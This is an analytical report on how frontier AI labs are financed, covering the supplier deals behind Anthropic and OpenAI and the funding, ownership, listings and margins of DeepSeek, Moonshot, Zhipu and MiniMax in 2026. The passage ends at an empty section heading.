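Critics call these deals circular. A supplier that gives a customer money to buy its products can report higher sales without any new outside demand. Those sales may raise the supplier's share price, and the lab's next funding round may raise the value of the supplier's stake, so both companies look healthier than they are. If people buy less AI than expected, the supplier loses both sales and part of its investment.

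One reply is that the suppliers' money is too small to account for the sales. Amazon's April agreement with Anthropic provides at most $20 billion in new financing, while Anthropic committed to spend $110 billion. Even if Anthropic spent all $20 billion on Amazon's services, it would have to find the other $90 billion elsewhere. The suppliers also deliver services that customers use, and Anthropic's customers paid enough to cover them. In the first half of 2026, its compute and infrastructure costs were about $9 billion, or 55% of its $16.3 billion in revenue.

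This reply is convincing for Anthropic in 2026. It would have been much weaker a year earlier, when the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure, so investors had to cover at least half of the bill. It is also weaker for OpenAI, whose revenue still covers less than half of its costs. Amazon's promised investment in OpenAI equals more than a third of what OpenAI has apparently agreed to spend with Amazon, compared with less than a fifth under Anthropic's April agreement. Some of Anthropic's revenue also comes from its suppliers, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy its models for their own use.

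Anthropic's future commitments pose a larger risk. They total about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although some run for two decades and the company can cancel others. If growth stopped, the suppliers' financing might stop too, when Anthropic would need it most. Google can hold back money when Anthropic misses a revenue target, but Anthropic would still owe Google the minimum payments.

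A default by Anthropic would hurt some suppliers far more than others. Its contract with Amazon is worth about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue each year, while its contract with Google is worth about 4% of Alphabet's and its contract with Akamai, a cloud company, 39% of Akamai's. Nscale, which is building data center capacity for Anthropic, has signed a contract worth about 23 times its own revenue. Amazon could easily replace the lost sales, but a loss on its Anthropic shares would be harder to absorb, since their recorded value is about a third of its 2025 revenue.

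### The fall in AI shares

American labs could still raise money on the stock market as of early December 2026, despite that autumn's fall in AI shares. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed price range and they rose on their first day of trading, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported.

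Anthropic may be a poor guide to how investors would treat a lab with OpenAI's losses. OpenAI was still seeking a higher valuation in November, but investors might not agree to it, and the delay to its listing leaves it dependent on private investors for longer. The labs' suppliers have also lost market value. The main index of American-listed chip companies fell by a quarter in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Five of the seven companies that bought Anthropic's shares in a private sale make or design chips, and they still completed the purchase. When share prices fell again on 4 December, Anthropic had already collected its money, but OpenAI's financing from Amazon was still conditional.

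## Who finances DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax?

Private investors put 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax in 2025, according to Rhodium Group. In the first eight months of 2026, the four labs raised 179 billion yuan (about $26 billion) through private rounds, stock market listings and later share sales. That is a twentyfold increase, but only about a fifth of what OpenAI's investors agreed to invest in March.

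The largest contributions to these labs came from a founder, Chinese technology companies and stock market investors. Government bodies own stakes in at least three of the four labs, but these are either very small or indirect. The central government's AI fund supplied less than 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first round of outside funding.

### DeepSeek's first outside round

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it with the profits of High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which trades shares using computer models. In July 2026 someone leaked a transcript of a meeting he had held with investors. Bloomberg could not confirm that the transcript is genuine. According to the long extracts in 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), Liang told the investors that the first few dozen employees had joined without thinking about the capital markets, and that the company had to support itself because the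 government would not give it any money.

DeepSeek opened talks with outside investors in April 2026 at a valuation of around $10 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Prepares for $71 Billion IPO Amid Rising Valuation* (2026). When the round closed in June, the valuation was more than five times as high. The largest investor was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Big Fund, the central government's semiconductor fund, did not lead the round, although many people had expected it to, Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*.

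The contributions named in the Chinese press add up almost exactly to the reported total of 51 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion):

| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its affiliate Puquan Capital | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital (3 each) | 12 |
| Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang (1.5 each) | 3 |
| National AI Fund | 0.98 |
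| Total | 50.98 |

These figures come from 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). They are all approximate but leave little room for another large state investor. The National AI Fund, a 60 billion yuan state fund set up in 2025, supplied 1.9% of the round. Some government money may also have come through the venture firms, which raise part of their capital from the state.

The terms gave outsiders very little power. The commercial investors reportedly hold their stakes through a partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes and can't sell for five years, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese share registers. The National AI Fund owned 0.28% of DeepSeek in August, but it was the only outside investor with a vote. It can't outvote Liang, who held 81.6%, but its stake makes a central government fund a formal shareholder, a status Tencent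 did not get for investing ten times as much.

Sources disagree about DeepSeek's valuation after the round. 界面新闻 put it at just over $50 billion, or about 338 billion yuan. Jiang and Chen put it at about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion), and other Chinese reports fall between the two. The National AI Fund's stake suggests that the lower figures are more likely to be right. If 0.98 billion yuan bought 0.28% of the company, DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion yuan, or $52 billion. This assumes that the fund paid the same price as other investors and bought no other shares.

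WireScreen also attributes 1.7% of DeepSeek to Tencent's co-founder Pony Ma and 1.0% to another co-founder, Xu Chenye, and describes this as personal exposure. The two stakes total 2.7%, close to the 2.9% that Tencent's 10 billion yuan would have bought at a valuation of 350 billion yuan. They may be Tencent's own investment, held through a mainland company registered in its founders' names.

### The second round

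DeepSeek began looking for more money within weeks. In July it wanted at least 10 billion yuan, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan ($71 billion) before the new money. China Money Network mistook the valuation for the amount DeepSeek hoped to raise. According to another report that month, the target was 50 billion yuan and investors were expected to sign in late August.

Then Liang suspended the deal. In late July, DeepSeek told some investors that they would not be signing in the coming days, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Liang paused it partly because he was frustrated that remarks attributed to him at the investor meeting had spread online. According to the posts, he said that Chinese AI depended on Nvidia's chips and persistently lagged behind American AI. Nothing in Fan and Li's account suggests that investors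 had lost interest.

After a short pause, the round was almost complete at 50 billion yuan by 9 September, according to 金融界's *新股消息* (2026). China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that DeepSeek then raised its target to 80 billion yuan and finally to about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). In *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, Gonzalez (2026) called the round one of the country's biggest ever.

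On 17 November DeepSeek updated its entry in the company register. A single partnership now holds 17.265% of DeepSeek on behalf of 31 new partners, according to 东方财富网's *9家券商入局DeepSeek，中信证券成行业最大“赢家”* (2026). If those partners paid the full 100 billion yuan, DeepSeek was worth about 579 billion yuan ($86 billion) after the round and 479 billion before it, almost exactly the minimum DeepSeek had asked for in July. Liang's 81.6% stake would have fallen to about 67% if he bought none of the new shares.

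State-linked investors seem to have played a larger part than in June. The reported newcomers included a fund linked to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and state investors from the city of Hefei, though the sizes of their stakes are not public. Nine brokerages also took part and together own about 1.6% of DeepSeek. Central or local governments control several of them, including CITIC Securities and CICC. The National AI Fund's stake would have fallen to about 0.23% unless it bought more.

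CITIC Securities holds 1.3% of DeepSeek, far more than the other eight brokerages combined. At the round's price, that stake would have cost about 7.7 billion yuan ($1.1 billion). The investment arms of more than 50 Chinese brokerages together put a little over 20 billion yuan into unlisted technology companies over the past three years. CITIC Securities is also the bank preparing DeepSeek's listing, so it will earn fees from the share sale, and the value of its own stake will depend on the price.

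DeepSeek needs the money mostly for computing. It is building a large data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). It also needs to keep its researchers, some of whom have left for ByteDance and the phone maker Xiaomi. DeepSeek had only about 300 employees in September, when it announced plans to hire another 150.

### The planned Shanghai listing

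DeepSeek plans to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. On 17 June 2026, the day after reports that the first round had closed, the exchange made this easier by publishing new listing guidance for companies that develop large AI models. DoNews' *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) explains that such a company doesn't need profits, or even much revenue. It must have released at least one model that people use on a large scale, either show a clear technical advantage or lead a national AI project, and disclose figures such as its number of users and how its models rank in public tests.

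DeepSeek's timetable for listing is uncertain. In July it aimed to finish its accounts by the end of December and to apply at the end of the year or in early 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO*. By October it was speeding up preparations for a possible listing in early 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). A company normally has to register a period of "tutoring" with a brokerage before it can apply to list in mainland China. CITIC Securities was already examining DeepSeek's business on 9 September, but the two had not yet signed a tutoring agreement. An application at the turn of the year would leave little time for the exchange's review before a listing in early 2027.

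Liang wants to use some of the proceeds to offer his main researchers more attractive shares, according to 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), which cites Reuters. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so they do little to keep an employee who has a cash offer from ByteDance. A listing would give the shares a market price and make them easier to sell after any lock-up period.

### Moonshot

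Moonshot makes the Kimi chatbot. Its valuation rose from about $4 billion in late 2025 to a reported $50 billion in August 2026. It raised $700 million in January at a valuation of $10 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Caixin Global (2026) described a round at $8 billion, which may be the same round valued before the new money was added or on other terms. Moonshot immediately opened another round at a valuation of $17 billion and later raised that valuation to $18 billion. By June it was $30 billion.

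Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, owns 51.8% of the company's Beijing business. Tencent and Alibaba are also investors. Press estimates of Alibaba's stake range from the mid-teens to 36%, and Moonshot has never confirmed any of them.

Moonshot's Beijing business has 13 direct shareholders, none of which is a government body. WireScreen traced each shareholder back to its own investors and found 18 government bodies, which together hold 18.1% of the business indirectly. It multiplied the stakes along each chain, so if a city owns 30% of a fund that owns 10% of a lab, the city's share of the lab is 3%.

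The largest government holder is the National Council for Social Security Fund, the national pension reserve, with 7.4%. The finance bureau of Shenzhen has 2.7%, the central agency that manages state-owned companies has 1.3%, and the city of Yangzhou has 1%. The other 14 government holders have less than 1% each. WireScreen lists state enterprises (4.5%) and guidance funds (3.6%) separately and warns against adding them to the total. It also leaves out state-linked insurers, which hold another 1.8%.

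So the state owns a larger part of Moonshot than of DeepSeek, but it probably has less say. Investors in a venture fund usually let its managers choose the companies. Like an American university that owns part of a start-up, the pension reserve may own part of Moonshot because it wanted a return and a fund manager picked the company. The figures for Yangzhou and the smaller holders are even weaker evidence of a decision to finance a frontier lab.

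The 18.1% also covers only the Beijing business. Like many Chinese start-ups, Moonshot has had a holding company abroad. Foreign venture investors usually hold their shares through such a company, and the shareholder register of Moonshot's is not public. Multiplying 18.1% by the $50 billion valuation would therefore not give the value of the state's stake.

Moonshot is preparing to list in Hong Kong. It was reportedly considering dismantling its foreign structure first, because Chinese regulators have pressured companies organised this way. It had filed confidentially by September, according to 凤凰网.

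### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax followed the next day. Each raised about $600 million, a small sum for a frontier lab. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million) in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which is more than it raised in the listing. Some of that loss may have been non-cash.

Zhipu's revenue rose 132% in 2025 to 724 million yuan ($105 million), and MiniMax's rose 159% to $79 million. Zhipu lost more than $6 for every dollar of revenue. MiniMax lost about $3 per dollar, or $250 million in total, but its loss is an adjusted figure, so the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI lost about $1.10 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

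Stock market investors didn't mind at first. By April, Zhipu's shares had risen more than 570% from their offering price and MiniMax's more than 470%. Both stocks moved by more than 10% in single trading sessions. In June, Zhipu was worth $95 billion, more than DeepSeek at the time, and MiniMax was worth $17.7 billion.

A high share price is useful to a company only if it sells more shares. In July, MiniMax raised HK$16 billion (about $2.1 billion) through a placement, which is a quick sale of new shares to selected investors, and convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares if the price rises enough to make that attractive. This was more than three times what it raised from its listing. It would cover about eight years of losses at the 2025 rate, though a growing lab will spend it much faster.

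The state's direct role in both companies is small. Government bodies own 4.9% of Zhipu, which grew out of the computer science department at Tsinghua, a public university in Beijing. The university owns another 3.5%. A group of eight shareholders who have agreed to vote together holds 30.2%. Tencent, Meituan and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group invested before the listing.

Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6%. The founder, Yan Junjie, owns 22.7% of the shares but controls the company because some of his shares carry extra votes. WireScreen gives no figure for state ownership of MiniMax.

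WireScreen also covers a fifth independent lab, StepFun, which is not included in Rhodium's total. StepFun raised about $717 million in January from investors including Shanghai state funds and the state-owned insurer China Life. Local governments have therefore invested openly in some model developers, and the four larger labs are not typical of all Chinese model developers.

### The four labs compared

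| | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market status | Private, preparing to list in Shanghai | Private, has reportedly filed in Hong Kong | Listed in Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | Listed in Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 |
| Known money raised in 2026 | 51 billion yuan in June, about 100 billion yuan in October ($22 billion in all) | $0.7 billion in January, plus later rounds | About $0.6 billion in the listing | About $0.6 billion in the listing, $2.1 billion in July |
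| Latest valuation | About $86 billion, November (calculated from the register) | $50 billion, August | $95 billion, June | $17.7 billion, June |
| Main owners | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% in August and about 67% after the second round | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% of the Beijing company | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | Yan Junjie, 22.7%; Alibaba, 12.6% |
| Government stake | 0.28% in August, not counting the second round | 18.1% of the Beijing company, all indirect | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | No figure |

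The valuations in the table come from different months, so they are not a ranking.

DeepSeek's June round, Moonshot's January round, the two listings and MiniMax's July sale come to about 78 billion yuan, which leaves roughly 100 billion of Rhodium's total unexplained. Moonshot's later rounds must account for some of it, and Zhipu may have sold more shares after its listing. Rhodium may also have counted DeepSeek's second round, which DeepSeek was still negotiating in August. If it did not, that round brings the total for the four labs to about 279 billion yuan ($41 billion) by November, about a third of what Anthropic received from its share sales that month.

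### Why all four depend on the stock market

None of the four labs seems able to pay for its plans from sales. Zhipu and MiniMax have reported large losses. DeepSeek has not published its accounts, but in September its annualized revenue was about $1 billion and it was raising 15 times as much. Investors are paying for revenue they expect years from now, and the stock market strongly influences how much they will pay.

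| Company | Valuation | Revenue measure | Valuation as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, June to July 2026 | $52 billion to $59 billion | $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion a year | 104 to 148 |
| DeepSeek, September to November 2026 | $86 billion | ARR of $1 billion | 86 |
| Zhipu, June 2026 | $95 billion | 2025 revenue of $105 million | About 900 |
| MiniMax, June 2026 | $17.7 billion | 2025 revenue of $79 million | About 220 |
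| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1,500 billion | Third-quarter revenue times four, $68 billion | 22 |

The multiples for Zhipu and MiniMax are inflated relative to the others because they use last year's revenue, and both companies have been growing quickly. DeepSeek's multiple is a fairer comparison, at about four times Anthropic's. Investors may expect DeepSeek to grow faster from a small base, or they may have few other leading Chinese labs to invest in.

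Such a high multiple lets the existing owners fund research while giving up less of the company. DeepSeek raised $15 billion by giving up about 17%. At Anthropic's multiple of 22, DeepSeek would have been worth about $22 billion before the round, and raising the same $15 billion would have meant giving up about 40%, so Liang would probably have raised less.

When share prices fall, the listed labs raise less from each new share, because they sell at roughly the market price. A fall also affects the private labs through their investors. The January listings set benchmarks for private labs' valuations, according to Caixin Global. A venture fund that buys Moonshot shares at a $50 billion valuation also needs to believe that it can sell them for more in Hong Kong. DeepSeek's first investors have even less flexibility, since they can't sell for five years.

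Enormous valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic have made investors in China more willing to value labs on the chance that a few will dominate the industry, according to an article on Global Neighbours. A fall in American AI shares could reverse that.

The STAR 50, an index of the largest companies on Shanghai's STAR Market, has reportedly fallen 43% since late July 2026. If a company's shares fell that much, it would have to sell 75% more of them to raise the same amount. The drop matters most for DeepSeek, which plans to list on the STAR Market. Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong, so the index doesn't measure their losses.

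The fall in prices does not seem to have cut or delayed any of the four labs' fundraising so far. DeepSeek doubled its second round from 50 billion to 100 billion yuan during the fall. The only documented delay was the pause in July, which had more to do with the leaked remarks than with the market. Moonshot had no firm date for its listing in August, but it reportedly filed in September.

The falling market may have affected the price. DeepSeek's annualized revenue more than doubled between the summer and September, yet the register suggests that investors bought in at about the pre-money valuation the company had sought in July. Investors may have become more cautious, or DeepSeek may have kept to a price it had already agreed and taken more money instead. The Shanghai listing will be a harder test of the price, because DeepSeek will have to sell shares to the same investors who have just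 driven down the rest of the STAR Market.

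## Why is private capital scarcer for Chinese labs?

Private investment in Chinese start-ups of all kinds fell between 2018 and 2024, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Foreign investors left, new rules cut off a large domestic source of funds, and start-ups lost their usual route to a stock market listing. Chinese labs also earn much less than American ones, which makes them less attractive to investors.

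### Foreign investors leave

Foreign firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs financed the first generation of Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. In 2018, deals with at least one foreign investor made up 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. By 2023, their share was roughly 20%. Dollar-denominated funds raised nearly 14% of new Chinese venture capital in 2021 but barely 1% by early 2025.

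For AI deals alone, Tng and George found a much lower foreign share, which peaked at 9% to 10% between 2018 and 2021 and was 3.7% in 2023. The databases may differ in whether they count a dollar fund with managers in Beijing as foreign. But both series fell by about 60%.

An American rule on outbound investment now makes it hard for this money to return. President Biden ordered it in August 2023, and it took effect in January 2025. It bans some American investments in Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum companies and requires investors to notify the government of others. In anticipation, many international firms had already split off their Chinese businesses, reduced them or left China. Most of the retreat therefore came before the rule took effect, and it had begun years earlier because of rising tension between the two governments.

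Beijing has added its own barrier. In late April 2026, China's main planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government approval, according to a second-hand report in Digital Today. The instruction followed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents with Chinese founders. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that the two companies have since separated and that Manus has raised $500 million on its own. A Chinese lab that wants American money may now have to satisfy both governments. DeepSeek's first outside round was closed to foreign investors, according to Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*.

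Some foreign money still arrives. Foreign-currency deals in all Chinese industries reached 67.3 billion yuan ($9.9 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, six times as much as a year earlier. According to PitchBook's data to 12 April, foreign investors took part in 2.9% of AI deals, which made up 21.6% of deal value, so a few large deals explain the rise. Most of these deals came before Beijing's instruction.

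Neither government's restrictions are aimed at Gulf investors. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, invested in Zhipu in a 2024 funding round, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in MiniMax's listing. That listing raised about $0.6 billion in total, so Abu Dhabi's contribution was small compared with the American rounds.

The loss of foreign money explains only part of the gap with the US. Even if foreign investors had doubled Chinese AI venture funding in 2025, from $10.5 billion to $21 billion, American companies would still have raised about ten times as much.

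### Domestic money and the loss of exits

Chinese private investors could not replace foreign ones. Banks had been selling wealth management products to savers and passing some of the money to venture funds. In 2018, new asset management rules restricted this, cutting off what Wang describes as the largest source of domestic private funding.

The government then cracked down on the internet companies that had made venture investors rich. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive behaviour, and the campaign spread to Tencent, Meituan and others. After the ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York, regulators opened a cybersecurity investigation, removed its apps from app stores and forced it to delist. Investors learned that a government decision could destroy much of a successful company's value.

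Most Chinese start-ups had aimed to list in New York. The American government was closing that route too, by threatening to remove Chinese companies from its exchanges in a dispute over auditing. Chinese companies can still legally list there, but they raise little. WeRide, which makes self-driving vehicles, raised only $120 million on Nasdaq in October 2024, at a valuation of $4.3 billion.

Without exits, venture funds struggle to raise new money. PitchBook put the value of exits from Chinese AI companies at $75.1 billion in 2021 and $8.3 billion in 2023. Most of the 2021 figure came from a single listing, that of the video company Kuaishou at a valuation of $61.7 billion, so the comparison exaggerates the decline. The time companies take to reach an exit is better evidence of the problem. The median Chinese AI company took five or six years in the late 2010s and nearly ten by 2025.

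By 2024, venture fundraising in China had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, and Wang reports that state-owned capital supplied 82% of new commitments to funds. Lighthouse Capital's estimate for yuan funds in 2023 was 41%. The state's share is unlikely to have doubled in a year, so the two estimates probably use different definitions of state money.

### How a redemption clause works

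Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones, and many must return money long before a typical AI company is ready to list. They protect themselves with redemption clauses, which oblige a company to buy back an investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a listing deadline, a valuation target or a revenue target. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include such a clause, according to Wang, and in roughly two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable.

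Suppose an invented lab, Heron, sells shares for 1 billion yuan at the start of 2024. It promises to list by the end of 2027 or buy the shares back at the original price plus 8% simple interest a year. Heron spends 200 million yuan a year more than it earns, which is modest for a lab, and its models improve on schedule. But the stock market is weak in 2027 and Heron can't list. It has 200 million yuan left and owes its investors 1.32 billion. A new investor would be reluctant to cover the difference, because the money would go to the old investors rather than to research.

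Heron's investors might prefer to wait another two years, but this is risky because guidance from China's Supreme People's Court says they must use the right within six months of the missed deadline. Each also knows that whoever claims first has the best chance of being paid. Some funds have pursued founders' personal assets, and founders who can't pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

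The clause affects Heron long before 2027, because it gives the founder a strong reason to cut an ambitious training run in 2025 and sell custom installations to local governments instead, if that makes a listing more likely. Shares sold on these terms are closer to a loan than to equity for a lab that needs years of research before it makes a profit.

Zhipu's investors had such a right if it failed to list by 2028, according to Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blog post about Zhipu's prospectus. Zhipu recorded the obligation as a liability until it listed in January 2026, when the obligation became ordinary equity. The strongest labs can get better terms, as DeepSeek did when its investors agreed not to sell for five years.

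### The revenue gap

Investors fund American labs partly because of their sales. Rhodium Group estimates that seven Chinese developers had a combined ARR of about $10.7 billion between March and August 2026, about a tenth of the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had together. ByteDance had about $4 billion of this and Alibaba $2.4 billion, according to ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Both can also pay for AI with money from their other businesses. The four independent Chinese labs had about $3.9 billion between them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which also depend on investors, had about 27 times as much.

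The gap is even wider in gross profit, the money a lab can put towards research after paying the direct costs of serving customers.

| Lab | ARR, 2026 ($bn) | Gross margin | Gross profit at that rate ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | about 65% | 42 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 39% (first quarter) | 16 |
| Zhipu | 1.6 | 26% (first half) | 0.42 |
| Moonshot | 1.0 | No figure | |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 18% (first half) | 0.14 |
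| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 45% (July) | 0.23 |

The last column is a rough calculation, because the margins and ARR figures come from different months. ARR also makes a fast-growing company's revenue look larger than it has been. MiniMax's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was only about $0.12 billion. China Money Network gives Zhipu's ARR as $1.8 billion, the figure the company gave investors.

Chinese revenue is growing fast, though. Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026), which uses a broader count than Rhodium's, puts the main Chinese developers' ARR at about $4 billion in December 2025 and nearly $13 billion by late August 2026. But Anthropic's ARR grew about sevenfold over roughly the same period, so the Chinese companies fell further behind.

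### Low prices

Most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50, while the best Claude models cost $2 to $4, according to estimates by Artificial Analysis in Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026). Prices started falling when many companies released similar products after ChatGPT. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and Wang estimates that the price war cut the cost of using them by more than 90%.

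Chinese consumers are used to free chatbots. ByteDance's Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but takes in less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day, mostly from commissions on online shopping. By comparison, the company's video app, Douyin, earns an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising. When ByteDance tested Doubao subscriptions at 68 to 500 yuan a month in May, users complained that the free version might get worse.

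It is less clear that a smaller share of users pay for Chinese apps. About 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 paid for them, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT's users that year. These figures come from Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, which summarises a study by Epoch AI. MiniMax's customers paid less each. A standard video plan cost about 55 yuan ($8) a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. However, the comparison is weak evidence about Chinese consumers, because MiniMax earned 73% of its revenue abroad in those nine months, according to China Innovation Watch.

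Business customers may matter more. Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) argues that American labs sell to profitable software and financial companies, while Chinese labs sell mostly to manufacturers and wholesalers with less money to spend and less to gain from AI. This probably explains part of the gap at home, but not why foreign customers also pay so little for Chinese models.

### Open weights

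Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computers can run the models without the lab. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how this has spread Chinese models around the world. But a cloud company that sells access to one of these models usually pays the lab no licence fee.

Zhipu's release of GLM 5.3 Flash shows how quickly a lab can lose customers to competitors selling the same model. On 26 August 2026, Zhipu published the weights and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where users can choose between suppliers of the same model. Twelve competitors were selling it a day later, and 26 by 15 September, eight of them at a lower price than Zhipu. In 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, and its own traffic fell by 70% even though total use of the model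 grew by 17%. Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

Moonshot is trying to collect some of this money. In July it published the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a licence that requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to sign a commercial agreement. It has been seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3 services. The talks are at an early stage. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, so Moonshot may struggle to enforce the licence against a company that refuses to pay.

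### Thin margins

Zhipu's gross margin fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%. The details suggest different causes, although both declines look like the result of price cuts.

Zhipu has moved from installing models on clients' own machines towards selling access to models on its own servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software use them. Installation brought in 73.7% of its revenue in 2025, at a margin of 48.8%, but only 13.5% in the first half of 2026. The margin on API sales is lower, though it rose from 18.9% to 24.6%. If neither margin had changed, the new mix alone would have cut Zhipu's overall margin to about 23%. But API sales can grow much faster, because they do not need engineers to set up each client's system.

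MiniMax's shift towards business services should have raised its overall margin. These services grew from 30% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 63% a year later. In the first nine months of 2025, they had a margin of 69.4%, against 4.7% for its consumer apps. At those margins, MiniMax would have kept about 46% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. It kept 18%, so the margin on business services must have fallen to around 26%. Huxiu blames the price war for much of the decline.

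DeepSeek's results show that cheap models can be profitable. Its API reportedly has a gross margin of 83%, close to Anthropic's, even though its prices are much lower. Epoch AI estimates a margin of 70% to 80% for the V4 models, largely because DeepSeek runs them unusually efficiently. DeepSeek's margin as a company is only 45%, probably because it also pays to run a free chatbot with about 130 million monthly users. But even an 83% margin earns a lab little profit when most of the spending on its models goes to other companies.

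### Price rises and foreign sales

Several labs raised their prices in 2026. Zhipu's average API price rose by 101% during the year, yet its customers used more than 40 times as many tokens, the pieces of text by which labs charge. These figures imply that revenue grew about eightyfold, but Rhodium found that Zhipu's ARR grew only about twentyfold from January to August. The figures may cover different periods, or many customers may have paid less than the listed price. In either case, demand clearly grew despite the price increase.

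DeepSeek raised some prices threefold to twelvefold and introduced higher charges at busy times. TMTPost's *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代* reported that it then released V4.1 Flash in September and cut prices again. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek launches V4.1 Flash model* put the planned cut for V4 Flash at up to 60%. Labs can evidently raise prices when a model is ahead of its rivals, but the advantage may last only until the next release.

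Sales abroad are a steadier source of growth. Chinese developers' overseas revenue has passed $2 billion a year, according to Huxiu. Moonshot earns more than half of its revenue abroad, MiniMax 61% and Zhipu about 40%. These sales make up for some of the weak spending at home, but foreign governments could reduce them by restricting Chinese models, as they have restricted investment.

### What the 2026 surge has eased

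The biggest reason money has returned is that the stock market reopened to new listings. Caixin Global's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) reports that listings in 2025 restored investors' hopes of an exit. Hong Kong had sped up its approvals for technology companies, and Zhipu, MiniMax and two chip designers listed there within eight days in January 2026, raising $2.4 billion. Chinese venture funds registered in the first five months of 2026 had 154 billion yuan ($22.8 billion), more than those registered in all of 2025, according to Yap. Much of the new money came from state-backed investors, so the total overstates the recovery in private capital.

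The recovery in exits is fragile. By late October, MiniMax's shares had fallen nearly 90% from their peak and briefly traded below their January offering price, and Zhipu's had lost more than 80% in four months. These falls make the prospect of a Hong Kong listing much less encouraging for Moonshot's investors. DeepSeek's second round still went ahead that autumn, so investors may just have become choosier about which labs to fund.

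Redemption clauses no longer matter to labs that have listed, but they show little sign of becoming rarer elsewhere. If listings slow again, more private start-ups will miss their listing deadlines, and investors will demand repayment just when new money is hardest to find.

Restrictions on American investment tightened in 2026, when Beijing added its own. The labs' revenue has improved but is still far too low to replace investors. MiniMax spent two and a half times its revenue on research in the first half of the year, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). At a gross margin of 18%, its revenue would have to grow about fourteenfold to cover the same research budget.

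## How much do China's large technology companies add?

China's large technology and telecom companies will spend about 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Rhodium Group. That is more than three times what DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have raised this year, and about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion Rhodium expects American companies to invest in data centers. The large companies' spending therefore narrows the gap with the US considerably. But their servers also run cloud services, advertising and shopping apps, so only part of the money goes to their AI labs.

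### Rhodium's estimate

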